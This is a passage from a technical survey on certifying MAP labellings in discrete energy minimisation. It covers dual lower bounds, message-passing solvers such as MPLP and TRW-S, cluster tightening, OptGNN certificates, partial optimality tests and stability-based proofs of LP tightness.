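$$c^\phi(u,i)=c(u,i)+\sum_{v}\phi_{v\to u}(i),\qquad \theta^\phi_{uv}(i,j)=\theta_{uv}(i,j)-\phi_{v\to u}(i)-\phi_{u\to v}(j),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $u$. The lower bound adds up the smallest entry at each node and each edge, whether or not the entries fit together:

$$B(\phi)=\sum_u\min_i c^\phi(u,i)+\sum_{uv}\min_{i,j}\theta^\phi_{uv}(i,j).$$

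Any labelling costs at least the smallest entry everywhere, so $B(\phi)$ is never above the least energy.

In the road-and-kerb example, $B$ is 3 before any cost moves. Now move 1 from the edge to the label kerb at pixel 2, and move 1 from the label kerb at pixel 1 to the edge:

| Costs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1: road, kerb | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Pixel 2: road, kerb | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Edge: road–road, road–kerb | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
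| Edge: kerb–kerb, kerb–road | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Sum of the minima | 3 | 4 |

The four energies haven't changed, but the bound has risen to 4, the same value that the local LP gave.

The best bound of this kind equals the minimum of the local LP. We can replace the LP's agreement constraints with terms in the objective, each equal to $\phi_{v\to u}(i)$ times $x(u,i)$ minus the sum of its pair variables, with the multiplier applied to the whole difference. These terms turn the original costs into the reparametrised ones. We can then minimise over each node and edge separately, and the minima sum to $B(\phi)$. By linear programming duality, maximising $B(\phi)$ over $\phi$ gives the minimum of the original LP.

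*MPLP++* (2020), which presents a parallel solver for dense graphs, notes that most solvers work on the dual because it has far fewer variables. The dual has $2L$ variables per edge instead of $L^2$, so the million-pixel grid with 256 labels needs about 1 billion dual variables instead of 130 billion edge variables.

On the triangle of nodes A, B and C from the previous section, the bound starts at 0, since each node's two allowed labels have cost 0 and each edge has a pair of equal labels with cost 0. (The tables here omit the forbidden labels.) In the table for edge AB, we add 1/4 at each end for label 2, which A and B share, and subtract 1/4 for the other allowed label, which is 1 at A and 3 at B. This raises the cost of the pair 2–2 from 0 to 1/2, lowers the cost of 1–3 from 1 to 1/2, and leaves the other two pairs at 1, so the edge's minimum is now 1/2.

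Each change on the edge requires the opposite change at the node. But A shares label 2 with B and label 1 with C, so after the same step on all three edges, the changes at A cancel. The changes at B and C cancel too. The node costs are zero again, and the bound is $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$. This is the LP's minimum, so no reparametrisation can give a higher bound.

### Checking the bound independently

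Every choice of $\phi$ gives a valid bound, although most give a poor one. A solver can therefore stop whenever time runs out, and a verifier need not trust it, because a bug in the solver can weaken the bound but not invalidate it. The verifier takes $\hat y$ and $\phi$, recomputes the costs from the original problem, and compares $E(\hat y)$ with $B(\phi)$. For Potts edges, this check takes time proportional to $L$ per edge instead of $L^2$, because the smallest entry is either the smallest entry for a pair of equal labels or the edge weight plus the smallest contribution from each end.

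If the two numbers are equal, $\hat y$ is optimal. If each node also has only one minimizing label, $\hat y$ is the only optimal labelling, as *Taxonomy of Dual Block-Coordinate Ascent Methods for Discrete Energy Minimization* (2020) points out.

The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A solver that overwrites its cost tables adds a small error at each update, so the tables end up describing a slightly different energy. Computing the bound from the original costs avoids this drift. The verifier can treat the stored $\phi$ as exact, because a floating-point number is an exact fraction and any $\phi$ is allowed. The only remaining error is the rounding in the verifier's own pass. If it rounds every operation down when computing $B(\phi)$ and up when computing $E(\hat y)$, it never understates the gap between them.

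Ordinary rounding to the nearest number needs an explicit allowance for error. Suppose a million-pixel grid has about three million minima, whose absolute values sum to 10 million. By the standard worst-case estimate, adding them one after another in double precision can produce an error of about 0.003. In single precision, which neural networks commonly use, the error can be about 2 million, so the bound would be almost useless. The actual error is usually far smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

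When energies are integers, a small numerical error can make it unsafe to round the bound up. If the true bound is exactly 1 and the computed one is 1.0000001, rounding up to the next whole number gives 2 and may certify a false claim. With integer costs, the verifier can avoid this by scaling $\phi$ to whole numbers too and using integer arithmetic throughout.

### Updating one edge at a time

MPLP, short for max-product linear programming, is a method by Globerson and Jaakkola that improves the bound one block of messages at a time. For an edge $uv$, one update has three steps:

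1. Move all the current cost at $u$ and $v$ into the edge's table.
2. For each label at $u$, find the smallest entry in the table with that label, and do the same for $v$.
3. Give each label half of its smallest entry as its new node cost, and subtract these amounts from the table.

Let $M$ be the smallest entry after the first step. The old minima at $u$, at $v$ and on the edge add up to at most $M$, since $M$ is the cost of one consistent choice. After the update, each node's minimum is $M/2$ and the edge's is zero, so the sum is $M$. The update therefore never lowers the bound, and no other way of dividing the costs of $u$, $v$ and their edge gives a higher sum.

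On the triangle, the bound starts at 0, stays at 0 after the update of AB, and rises to 1/2 after BC and 5/4 after CA. A second pass raises it to about 1.41, and it approaches 1.5 with further passes. *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (2012) states the same monotone behaviour for a maximisation problem, where the bound lies above the optimum and decreases.

### Trees, TRW and TRW-S

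Tree-reweighted message passing (TRW) uses larger pieces. It writes the energy as a weighted average of energies on trees, finds the minimum on each tree by dynamic programming, and averages the minima. The triangle contains three trees, each missing one edge. With equal weights, each edge appears in two of the three trees, so its cost in those trees is 3/2 instead of 1. The middle node of each tree shares a label with each neighbour, but no label with both, so at least one of the tree's two edges joins different labels. Each tree's minimum is therefore 3/2, and so is the average, which means TRW reaches the LP's value before passing any messages.

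If one labelling is optimal on every tree, its energy equals the bound, so it is optimal for the whole graph. Kolmogorov and Wainwright (2012), in *On the optimality of tree-reweighted max-product message-passing*, call this strong tree agreement. It can't happen on the triangle, where the bound stays below the least energy.

In the original TRW, the bound can go down and the messages may never converge. Kolmogorov's sequential version, TRW-S, fixes this by visiting the nodes in order. At each node $u$, it first collects costs from all the node's edges. For each label at $u$, it moves the smallest entry with that label from each edge to the node, which never lowers the bound. It then passes equal shares of the collected cost to the edges that lead to later nodes, and may keep a remainder at $u$. This leaves the bound unchanged because, for example, passing on a third of the node's cost moves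 a third of its minimum. After the last node, TRW-S visits the nodes in reverse order.

On a chain, one forward sweep carries all the cost to the last node and finds the exact minimum there, as dynamic programming does. *Generalized sequential tree-reweighted message passing* (2012) extends the method to costs on larger groups of nodes and proves that the bound still never decreases.

### Where the updates get stuck, and subgradients

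A bound that never falls can still stop too early. The function $B$ is concave but made of flat pieces, and at a ridge between pieces an improvement may require several variables to change together. For example, take the function

$$\min(2x-y,\;2y-x,\;1).$$

At $x=y=0$ its value is 0, and changing $x$ alone or $y$ alone lowers it. Yet at $x=y=1$ its value is 1.

The test for whether message passing is stuck starts by keeping only the lowest-energy labels at each node and the lowest-energy pairs on each edge. It then repeatedly deletes any label that has no remaining partner along one of its edges, together with the pairs that contain that label. Lev-Ran, Arkhipov and Kolmogorov (2026) state in *Tighter relaxations for MAP-MRF optimization via Singleton Arc Consistency* that if some labels survive at every node, updates such as those of TRW-S can't raise the bound any further. Savchynskyy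 shows that this condition always holds at the LP's optimum, but can also hold below it. On trees and in problems with two labels, however, it holds only at the optimum. Kolmogorov and Wainwright prove the two-label result for TRW, and also show how to identify the correct labels at some nodes without solving the whole problem.

Subgradient methods do reach the LP's optimum in the limit. Dual decomposition splits the energy into trees, as TRW does, and finds a best labelling for each tree. *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* (2012) traces its use in this field to two papers from 2007. Where the labellings differ at a node, the method raises the energy of each chosen label in the trees that use it and lowers it in the trees that don't, keeping the label's total energy the same. This makes the labellings more likely to agree in the next round.

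The step size has to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. Steps of constant size can leave the method oscillating around the optimum. Even a tiny step can lower the bound, so the solver should keep the best bound it has found, which remains valid. The method is slow because its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, so by Savchynskyy's estimate an accuracy of 0.1 takes 100 times as many steps as an accuracy of 1.

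### Why belief propagation and mean field don't give this bound

Loopy belief propagation and mean field also pass messages between neighbours, and both are common inside neural networks. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (2013) compares them with a probabilistic version of TRW. All three estimate $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(-E(y))$ over all labellings. The sum includes the best labelling, so $-\log Z$ is at most the minimum energy, and an upper bound on $\log Z$ gives a lower bound on that minimum. TRW, which weights each edge by the probability that a randomly drawn tree contains it, produces such an upper bound.

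Loopy belief propagation is the special case in which every weight is 1. Those weights are correct only if the graph is a tree, in which case the method is exact. On a graph with cycles, it can overestimate or underestimate $\log Z$.

Mean field treats the nodes as independent and minimises the expected energy minus the entropy. The global minimum of this objective is a lower bound on the least energy, because independent distributions include the one that puts all its weight on the best labelling. But the objective isn't convex, so the updates can stop at a poor local optimum. For example, suppose two pixels each have cost 0 for road and 1 for kerb, and are joined by a Potts edge of weight 10. If mean field starts near kerb–kerb, it stays there and returns a value close to 2, although the least energy is 0.

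A verifier can still use the messages of loopy belief propagation by treating them as a choice of $\phi$ and computing $B(\phi)$. The result is a valid bound, though nothing in the method tends to make it tight.

### Adding clusters to close the gap

The triangle's remaining gap, between the bound of 1.5 and the least energy of 2, comes from the LP itself, so a better dual solver can't close it. We can close it by adding a cost table over all three nodes. The table starts with only zeros, so adding it changes no energy, and we then move each edge's whole cost into the table. Of the eight allowed labellings, six give exactly two nodes the same label and cost 2, and the other two give all three nodes different labels and cost 3. The table's minimum is therefore 2 and all other costs are zero, so the bound equals the least energy.

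On large problems, the solver has to choose which clusters to use, because a table over three nodes with 256 labels each has almost 17 million entries. A pixel grid that joins only horizontal and vertical neighbours has no triangles, so the solver has to add edges of zero cost to make them. *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* adds clusters that are guaranteed to improve the bound, restarts from the existing messages, and found the MAP labelling for nearly all of its test problems.

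Lev-Ran and colleagues find clusters by looking for contradictions. At the triangle's bound of 1.5, the lowest-valued pairs are 2–2 and 1–3 on AB, 3–3 and 2–1 on BC, and 1–1 and 3–2 on CA. Each of these labels has a partner on both edges at its node, so the updates make no further progress. With only these pairs allowed, fixing A to label 2 forces B to 2, C to 1 and then A to 1, a contradiction. Fixing A to 1 likewise forces A to 2. No label works at A, so the three nodes form a useful cluster.

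An earlier method by Sontag, Choe and Li searched for frustrated cycles, which are cycles that force such contradictions. Lev-Ran and colleagues prove that their search, with unlimited depth, also finds clusters that strictly raise the bound whenever such a cycle exists. It can also find others, including some that rule out fractional solutions without immediately raising the bound. The search fails if fixing a label never leads to a contradiction, even when the bound is still below the least energy.

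Another option is to solve the difficult part of the graph exactly. *Exact MAP-Inference by Confining Combinatorial Search with LP Relaxation* (2020) keeps the LP's labels where they are integral and searches exhaustively elsewhere. The combined labelling is optimal if, on each edge between the two parts, the chosen labels form a minimum-cost pair. Many choices of $\phi$ usually give the same optimal bound, but success also depends on which reparametrisation is used, so the method first rearranges the costs without lowering the bound.

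### Speed and problem sizes

Lev-Ran and colleagues tested their method on 14 problems from a 2022 solver competition, using a laptop processor and a 300-second limit. They left out three easier problems that the methods solved immediately. Their method's final bound was higher than the frustrated-cycle search's on 12 problems, though sometimes only slightly, and equal on the other two.

They also compared it with toulbar2, which won the competition for finding good labellings and combines related bounds with branch-and-bound search. The new method reached a much higher bound on seven problems, a similar one on six, and a lower one on a problem called 1CKK. Higher bounds are better in this selection of the results:

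| Problem | Cluster method | toulbar2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80 grid | −10,772.9 in 47 s | −11,922.6 in 50 s |
| Protein folding | −4,517.3 in 0.9 s | −5,388.6 in 2 s |
| Object detection | −11,653 at 300 s | −22,533 at 300 s |
| 1CKK | −12,764 at 300 s | −12,712.4 in 25 s |
| Satellite scheduling | 0.174 in 10 s | 0.174 in 0.09 s |

On the six problems with similar bounds, toulbar2 was faster, by a factor of about 100 on the satellite problem. The object-detection bound was still rising when time ran out.

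These problems are small compared with images. The 80 × 80 grid has 6,400 nodes, and a million-pixel image has more than 150 times as many. Plain TRW can run on whole images, as in the stereo comparison described earlier, but its bound is at best equal to the local LP's. The published tables list bounds without the energies of the best labellings, so they show which method gives the tighter bound but not how large the remaining gap is.

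### OptGNN, a learned solver with certificates

Since any $\phi$ gives a valid bound, a neural network could propose one. *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a semidefinite relaxation. Its graph neural network, OptGNN, has layers that resemble the steps of a solver.

The main example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node has a label $x_i$ of $1$ or $-1$, and an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ contributes $\tfrac12(1-x_ix_j)$. The relaxation replaces each label with a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and each product with the inner product $\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$. A simple solver repeatedly moves each vector away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors and rescales it to length 1. An OptGNN layer does something similar,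 but first multiplies the node's vector and its neighbours' sum by a learned matrix. Training minimises the relaxed objective, so it needs no solved examples. At the end, the program divides the vectors into two groups 1,000 times, each time with a random plane through the origin, and keeps the best division.

The word "optimal" in the title depends on the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a theorem by Raghavendra implies that, for a large class of problems that includes Max-Cut, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case approximation factor than a certain semidefinite program. Yau and colleagues prove that message passing solves this program to any accuracy $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}\Phi^4$, where $\Phi$ is the size of the problem. With the right weights, a network with that many layers and sufficiently long vectors can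 therefore match the best factor.

The networks in the experiments are much smaller, most with 8 or 16 layers and vectors of 4 to 64 numbers. According to the paper, optimising the relaxation with such short vectors is itself NP-hard. The theorem shows only what the architecture can represent, so it gives no worst-case guarantee for the trained networks.

OptGNN's results were good but not the best available. On Max-Cut, its average cut was within 1.1% of what the commercial solver Gurobi found in 8 seconds on every dataset, but on most of the datasets Gurobi beat OptGNN in 0.1 seconds. On random logic problems with 100 variables and 400 clauses, OptGNN left 4.46 clauses unsatisfied on average, while a single run of WalkSAT, a classic local search, left 0.94 in about the same time. None of the tests involved labelling images.

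The certificates don't depend on how well the network has learned. Write the relaxed problem as minimising $\langle C,X\rangle$, where $X$ is the matrix of inner products of the $N$ vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1. For any numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$,

$$\langle C,X\rangle=\langle C+\mathrm{diag}(\lambda),X\rangle-\sum_i\lambda_i\;\ge\;N\,\lambda_{\min}\big(C+\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\big)-\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

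where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The $\lambda_i$ play the same role as $\phi$: bad values weaken the bound but can't make it false. A rigorous check does need a proven lower bound on the eigenvalue, because $N$ multiplies any rounding error in it.

OptGNN sets $\lambda_i$ to half the length of the sum of the neighbours' vectors. In a graph of three nodes joined pairwise, the best vectors point 120° apart, so each $\lambda_i$ is 1/2. The entry of $C$ for each pair of nodes is also 1/2. After adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the sum of the three inner products is at least $-1.5$. A cut can therefore have at most 2.25 edges, and since the number of edges is whole, the maximum is 2.

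For random graphs of 100 nodes, Yau and colleagues report that computing the vectors and the certificate took at most 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for a standard semidefinite solver. The certificates were looser than the solver's by about 20, apparently measured in cut edges.

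## What closeness in energy says about the labels

Approximation factors and dual bounds concern energy, but the system outputs labels, and two labellings can have almost the same energy and differ everywhere. Suppose each pixel in a row of 100 is either road or kerb, with a Potts edge of weight 10 between neighbours. Every label costs zero, except that kerb costs 1 at the first pixel. The best labelling is road everywhere, with energy 0. Kerb everywhere has energy 1, the second-lowest possible, but differs from the best labelling at all 100 pixels. A labelling can also have much higher energy than the best one and still match it almost everywhere. If kerb costs 1,000 at the first pixel, a labelling with kerb only there has energy 1,010 but matches the best labelling at the other 99 pixels.

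### Why a factor is weak evidence

As the road-and-kerb example showed, adding a constant to every label's cost at one node changes the factor but not the ranking of the labellings. If the least energy is 100 and an algorithm returns a labelling with energy 200, adding 10,000 raises these to 10,100 and 10,200. The factor falls from 2 to about 1.01, although the returned labelling and its errors are unchanged.

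Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Subtracting 90 turns the energies into 10 and 110, a factor of 11. Subtracting 100 makes the lowest energy zero, and then only a labelling with that energy satisfies a guarantee with any factor. A guarantee that requires non-negative costs is therefore strongest if the user first subtracts each node's lowest cost from all the costs at that node. Scores from a neural network have no natural zero. If the network turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, adding a constant to all the scores at a pixel does not change the probabilities.

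In its strict form, claim (a) is that no rival has lower energy than $\hat y$. An approximation factor is seldom enough to verify this. On one of the stereo pairs described earlier, expansion moves reached an energy of 657,005. Even a guaranteed factor of 2 would allow a labelling with energy 328,503. To rule out a rival whose energy is lower by just 1, the factor would have to be below about 1.0000015.

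The same difficulty arises with a single label. To prove that a pixel is road in every best labelling, a verifier must show that the least energy with road at that pixel is below the least energy with any other label there. In a large image, these two minima usually differ by a tiny fraction of the total energy. If an algorithm finds each minimum only to within a factor of 2, the comparison is conclusive only when one result is more than twice the other.

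### A factor of 2 on a stereo image

On real data, a labelling whose energy is within a factor of 2 of the optimum can still differ from the exact MAP labelling on almost every label. *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) shows such a labelling for a stereo depth problem, and it agrees with the exact one on less than 1% of the labels. The solution of the local LP for the same problem agrees with the exact labelling on more than 99%.

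The paper doesn't explain how the bad labelling was built, but one could come from replacing every depth label in the MAP labelling with the next one up, and the last label with the first. In a Potts model this changes no edge cost, because neighbours have equal labels after the shift exactly when they did before. If the total node cost rises by no more than the minimum energy, the new labelling's energy is within a factor of 2 of the minimum, even though the labelling is wrong at every pixel. On a blank wall, where a pixel looks much like the one next to it, the node costs may hardly rise.

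In their 2021 paper on expansion moves, Lang and colleagues cite this result as a fact about MAP problems in computer vision generally. The evidence is a single stereo problem, and the percentage depends on the zero point of the node costs, since raising them all by a constant brings more labellings within a factor of 2 of the optimum. But one example is enough to show that this factor can't guarantee even a few correct labels on a realistic problem.

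Algorithms do much better in practice than their approximation factors guarantee. The 2021 paper compares two labellings of the same stereo scene. Expansion moves produced one in less than ten seconds, and an integer programming solver took more than four hours to find the exact one. The two labellings agree on over 99% of the pixels. This is encouraging about the algorithm, but it can't serve as a certificate, because measuring the agreement requires the exact labelling.

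### From an energy gap to single labels

An integral LP solution settles claim (a), and the LP has one for some real images. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested three segmentation problems with 68,160 nodes and five or eight labels, and the LP solution matched the MAP labelling at every node. On three smaller stereo problems, with roughly 23,000 to 28,000 nodes, it matched at 98–99% of nodes. Even when the LP solution is integral, another labelling may have the same energy, so a claim about the labels themselves also needs a proof that the best labelling is unique.

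When the LP isn't tight, a dual bound $B(\phi)$ still gives a gap for the specific problem, $E(\hat y)-B(\phi)$, which is usually far smaller than the worst-case factor implies. Komodakis and colleagues showed that a variant of expansion moves can compute such a bound with almost no extra computation. Lang and colleagues noted in 2021 that this variant's bounds, expressed as ratios, are sometimes very close to 1.

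A gap can also rule out individual labels, by an argument that follows directly from how the bound works. The bound adds up the lowest entry at each node and edge. A labelling that gives node $u$ the label $i$ can't use the lowest entry at $u$ unless $i$ has it, so its energy satisfies

$$E(y)\;\ge\;B(\phi)+c^\phi(u,i)-\min_j c^\phi(u,j).$$

If the right side is greater than $E(\hat y)$, no best labelling gives $u$ the label $i$. If this rules out all but one label at $u$, every best labelling gives $u$ the remaining label.

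In the road-and-kerb example, the reparametrisation from the previous section gave a bound of 4, equal to the energy of road–road, so the gap is zero. At pixel 1 the new costs are 1 for road and 3 for kerb, so the test excludes kerb. At pixel 2 both labels cost 3, so the test excludes neither. Moving 1.5 instead of 1 through the edge keeps the bound at 4 but raises the cost of kerb at pixel 2 to 3.5, and the test then excludes kerb at both pixels.

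This test works poorly on large images because the gap is a single number for the whole image. Suppose an image contains 100 separate copies of the triangle on which the local LP gives 1.5 and the least energy is 2. Each copy adds 0.5 to the gap, for a total of 50. Even at a pixel far from all the copies, where the right label may be obvious, the test can then exclude a label only if its cost exceeds the lowest by more than 50.

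### Proving part of a labelling optimal

Partial optimality methods avoid this problem by examining one part of the graph at a time. They look for a set of nodes $A$ and a labelling $y$ of those nodes that provably belongs to a best labelling of the whole graph. *Partial Optimality by Pruning for MAP-Inference with General Graphical Models* (Swoboda, Shekhovtsov and colleagues, 2014) uses a test that works for any edge costs.

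The test puts $y$ at the greatest possible disadvantage. For each edge $uv$ that leaves $A$, with $u$ inside, it removes the edge and adds a cost to $u$ instead:

- For the tested label $y_u$, it adds the largest cost the edge could have, $\max_j\theta_{uv}(y_u,j)$.
- For any other label $i$, it adds the smallest, $\min_j\theta_{uv}(i,j)$.

If $y$ still has the least energy on $A$ after these changes, it passes.

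The test is sound because replacing the labels on $A$ with $y$ never raises the energy of a labelling $x$ of the whole graph. Where the replacement changes the label at $u$, the cost of a boundary edge rises by at most its largest cost for $y_u$ minus its smallest cost for $x_u$, which is the difference that the test added to the node costs. The true energy therefore rises by no more than the energy in the test does, and the energy in the test cannot rise because $y$ is optimal there. Applying the replacement to a best labelling thus gives a best labelling that agrees with $y$ on all of $A$.

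In a Potts model, the rule adds the full weight of every boundary edge to the energy of the tested label and nothing to the energy of any other label. In the road-and-kerb example, pixel 1 has energy 1 for road and 4 for kerb, and one edge of weight 2. Road's energy becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is below 4, so road is correct at pixel 1 whatever label pixel 2 takes. For a single pixel, this is the same as dead-end elimination, an older test that uses only a node and its immediate neighbours.

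A set of pixels can pass even when each pixel in it fails alone. Suppose the first two pixels of a long row each have energy 0 for road and 1.5 for kerb, and all edges have weight 2. The first pixel fails alone because, if its neighbour is kerb, road has energy 2 and kerb only 1.5. The second pixel also fails, since it has two neighbours and road would have energy 4 if both were kerb. The pair has only one boundary edge, so if the pixel across it is kerb, labelling both pixels road gives energy 2. Labelling both kerb gives 3, and the two mixed labellings give at least 3.5, so the pair passes.

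Finding the least energy on $A$ is NP-hard, so Swoboda and colleagues solve the local LP on $A$ instead. If $y$ attains the LP's minimum, no labelling of $A$ has lower energy, and the proof still holds. To choose $A$, their method starts with all the nodes where the LP solution for the whole graph is integral. It adds the boundary costs, solves the LP on $A$, and drops every node that has become fractional and every boundary node whose label has changed. It repeats these steps until a round removes no nodes and leaves the labelling unchanged. The remaining set may be empty.

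*Maximum Persistency in Energy Minimization* (Shekhovtsov, 2014) gives a condition that generalizes many earlier tests and that a linear program can check in polynomial time. *Maximum Persistency via Iterative Relaxed Inference in Graphical Models* (Shekhovtsov, Swoboda and Savchynskyy, 2015) makes this practical for large problems. The method starts with an approximate labelling $y$ and a rule that replaces every label with the one in $y$. A linear program then checks whether the rule lowers the energy of every labelling it changes, including fractional ones. If it doesn't, the method removes the replacements that caused the failure from the rule and repeats the check.

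Any label that the final rule replaces can't belong to a best labelling, so the method can narrow a pixel down from, say, 16 depths to three even when it can't determine the exact depth. If the dual solver stops early, the method excludes fewer labels but still never excludes a correct one. The method takes about as long as a single run of the solver.

Older methods use minimum cuts. Roof duality, for two-label problems, solves a relaxation in which every integral value is provably correct. Extensions to more labels convert the problem into a two-label one and find fewer correct labels as the number of labels grows. Kovtun's method for Potts models builds auxiliary submodular problems. *On Partial Opimality by Auxiliary Submodular Problems* (Shekhovtsov and Hlaváč, 2011) proves that the labels this method finds satisfy a condition based on the LP, and that with two labels the LP finds at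 least as many. Any labelling that no expansion move can improve also has the labels found by Kovtun's method.

The share of nodes that a method can settle varies widely between problems. Pruning starts from the integral nodes of the LP, so it can't settle any others. On the stereo and segmentation problems of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, this limit would allow nearly all nodes to be settled, but a node with the right LP value can still fail the test, because the test uses the worst case for every neighbour outside $A$. Kovtun's method depends on strong node costs, and Shekhovtsov and colleagues report that it settles drastically fewer nodes without them. In their comparison on two stereo models, earlier LP-based methods settled more nodes but were extremely slow.

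### When an integral value is wrong

With two labels and costs only on nodes and edges, it is safe to skip the test and trust the LP wherever its solution is integral, but with more labels it isn't, as both Swoboda and colleagues and Lang and colleagues warn. A Potts model with four nodes shows why.

The earlier triangle A, B, C has edges of weight 10. A may have label 1 or 2, B may have 2 or 3, and C may have 1 or 3, all at no cost. Each may now also have label 4, at a cost of 6. A fourth node, D, has edges of weight 1 to the other three, and may have label 4 at a cost of 2 or label 5 at no cost.

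| Solution | Node costs | Edge costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four nodes have label 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| D has label 5, the others have label 4 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| D has label 5, the others two of labels 1–3 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| LP: D has label 5, the others split evenly | 0 | 18 | 18 |

D is the only node where the LP puts full weight on one label, and it chooses label 5 where the best labelling has label 4. Every LP solution gives D label 5. Each unit of label 4 at A, B or C adds 6 to the energy and removes at most 5 on the triangle and 1 on the edge to D, so it never lowers the total. Any weight on label 4 at D then only adds that label's own energy.

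The partial optimality test detects the error. When $A$ contains only D, label 5 incurs the penalties on all three edges, for a total of 3, while label 4 has a total of 2, so label 5 fails the test.

### Why learned models often have tight relaxations

In practice the local LP is tight much more often than the worst case suggests, especially for models whose costs come from training. Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015), in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*, trace this to the training itself. Let $\bar y$ be the correct labelling of a training example, $y^*$ the labelling of least energy, and $\mathrm{LP}$ the minimum of the relaxation. Then

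$$E(\bar y)-\mathrm{LP}=\big[E(\bar y)-E(y^*)\big]+\big[E(y^*)-\mathrm{LP}\big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, and the second is the LP's gap on this example. Exact MAP labelling is too slow to run repeatedly during training, so many systems use the LP instead. Training with the LP reduces an upper bound on the left side, which also limits the gap. Training with exact labelling reduces only the first bracket, so the gap may stay large or even grow.

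Earlier experiments by other groups fit this account. These are the shares of problems on which the LP had an integral solution:

| Task | Trained with the LP | Trained with exact labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 92.88% | 83.47% |
| Assigning several labels to yeast genes | 99.57% | 17.7% |

Meshi and colleagues repeated the yeast experiment and found nearly 100% and close to 0%. When they trained on random labels, the LP was still tight on every training example, although the predictions were useless. With random weights instead of trained ones, it was not tight in any of 20 trials. A tight relaxation is therefore not evidence that a model is accurate.

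Training only partly explains why relaxations are tight. On a scene-labelling task, and on separating horses from their backgrounds in photographs, both exact training and training with the LP gave tight relaxations for most examples. For the scenes, Meshi and colleagues suspected that the node scores were strong enough to decide most labels without the edges. When they weakened those scores by adding noise to the input features, the gap reappeared under exact training. They also constructed a small training set on which training with the LP leaves a gap of 1, though they consider such a case unlikely in a real application. The vision models tested by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan had mostly hand-set costs, so their tightness needs another explanation.

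Meshi and colleagues also prove that tightness carries over from training examples to new ones, provided the best integral solution beats the best fractional one by a margin $\gamma$ on most training examples. With $M$ examples, the main error term in their bound is proportional to

$$\frac{q^{1.5}\,B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt M},$$

where $q$ is the number of LP variables, and $B$ and $R$ limit the size of the model's weights and features. The bound is informative only if this term is below 1. The horse photographs have about 58,000 pixels each, so on an ordinary pixel grid $q$ is about 580,000. With the 50 training images that they used, and with $BR=\gamma$, the expression comes to about 60 million. In the experiments, training and test tightness were almost the same, but the theorem is much too weak to guarantee this for images. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as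 the training data, which an attacker's images don't, and that the scores are linear in the weights, which a deep network's aren't.

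## Testing whether a labelling survives changes in the scores

Claim (b) is that a labelling stays the best for every set of scores in a range. The range contains infinitely many sets, so a verifier can't check each one. But each labelling has a worst-case set in the range, and checking that set is enough. The first results of this kind let the edge weights vary and kept the node costs fixed.

### Stability to changes in edge weights

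An instance is $(2,1)$-stable if its MAP labelling stays the unique optimum when each edge weight falls by any amount up to half. Lang and colleagues vary the edge weights because these are often only rough estimates of how similar two neighbours are.

Say that a labelling cuts an edge if it gives the two ends different labels. In a Potts model, the energies of a labelling $g$ and a rival $y$ then differ by

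$$E(y)-E(g)=\sum_u\big[c(u,y_u)-c(u,g_u)\big]+\sum_{\text{cut by }y\text{ only}}w(u,v)-\sum_{\text{cut by }g\text{ only}}w(u,v).$$

This difference is smallest when the edges that $g$ leaves uncut have their lowest weights and the edges that $g$ cuts have their highest. These weights don't depend on $y$, so the same weights are the worst case for $g$ against every rival. To check $(2,1)$-stability, it is enough to halve the weights of the uncut edges and test whether $g$ is still the only best labelling.

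In the road-and-kerb example, the labelling road–road leaves the single edge uncut. Halving the edge's weight from 2 to 1 lowers the energy of road–kerb from 5 to 4, equal to that of road–road, so the example is not quite $(2,1)$-stable.

Checking even a single set of weights is still a MAP problem and can be as hard as the original one. In *Block Stability for MAP Inference*, Lang and colleagues used integer programs to check stability, which can take exponential time.

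### Why the local LP is tight on stable instances

Lang and colleagues proved that the local LP is tight on every $(2,1)$-stable instance. To prove this, they assumed that some LP solution $x$ differs from the MAP labelling $g$, and used $x$ to build a labelling that contradicts stability. The proof below uses the simpler constants from their later papers.

First mix the two solutions into $x'=(1-\varepsilon)g+\varepsilon x$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/k$ and $k$ is the number of labels. Then draw a label $i$ at random and a threshold $r$ uniformly between 0 and $1/k$. Every node with $x'(u,i)>r$ takes label $i$, and all other nodes keep their labels from $g$. Let $D'(u,v)$ be the share of the earth that has to move along an edge under $x'$. The random labelling has three properties:

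- Node $u$ ends up with label $i$ with probability exactly $x'(u,i)$.
- An edge that $g$ leaves uncut becomes cut with probability at most $2D'(u,v)$.
- An edge that $g$ cuts stays cut with probability exactly $D'(u,v)$.

We now halve the weights of the uncut edges of $g$ when measuring energy. The factor 2 in the second property cancels the halving, so every edge adds at most $w(u,v)\,D'(u,v)$ on average, which is its contribution to the original LP objective at $x'$. The expected energy of the random labelling is therefore at most the original LP value of $x'$. That value is at most $E(g)$, because $x'$ is a mixture of $g$ and an LP solution whose value is no higher than that of $g$.

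Halving the weights of the uncut edges doesn't change the energy of $g$. So under the halved weights, the random labelling's energy is on average no higher than that of $g$. But stability requires every labelling other than $g$ to have strictly higher energy under those weights, and the rounding produces one of these labellings with positive probability. This is a contradiction, so the LP's only solution is $g$.

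The proof needs the instance to be stable by a factor of 2, the same factor that Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding loses on the edges, so the stability fully offsets the loss.

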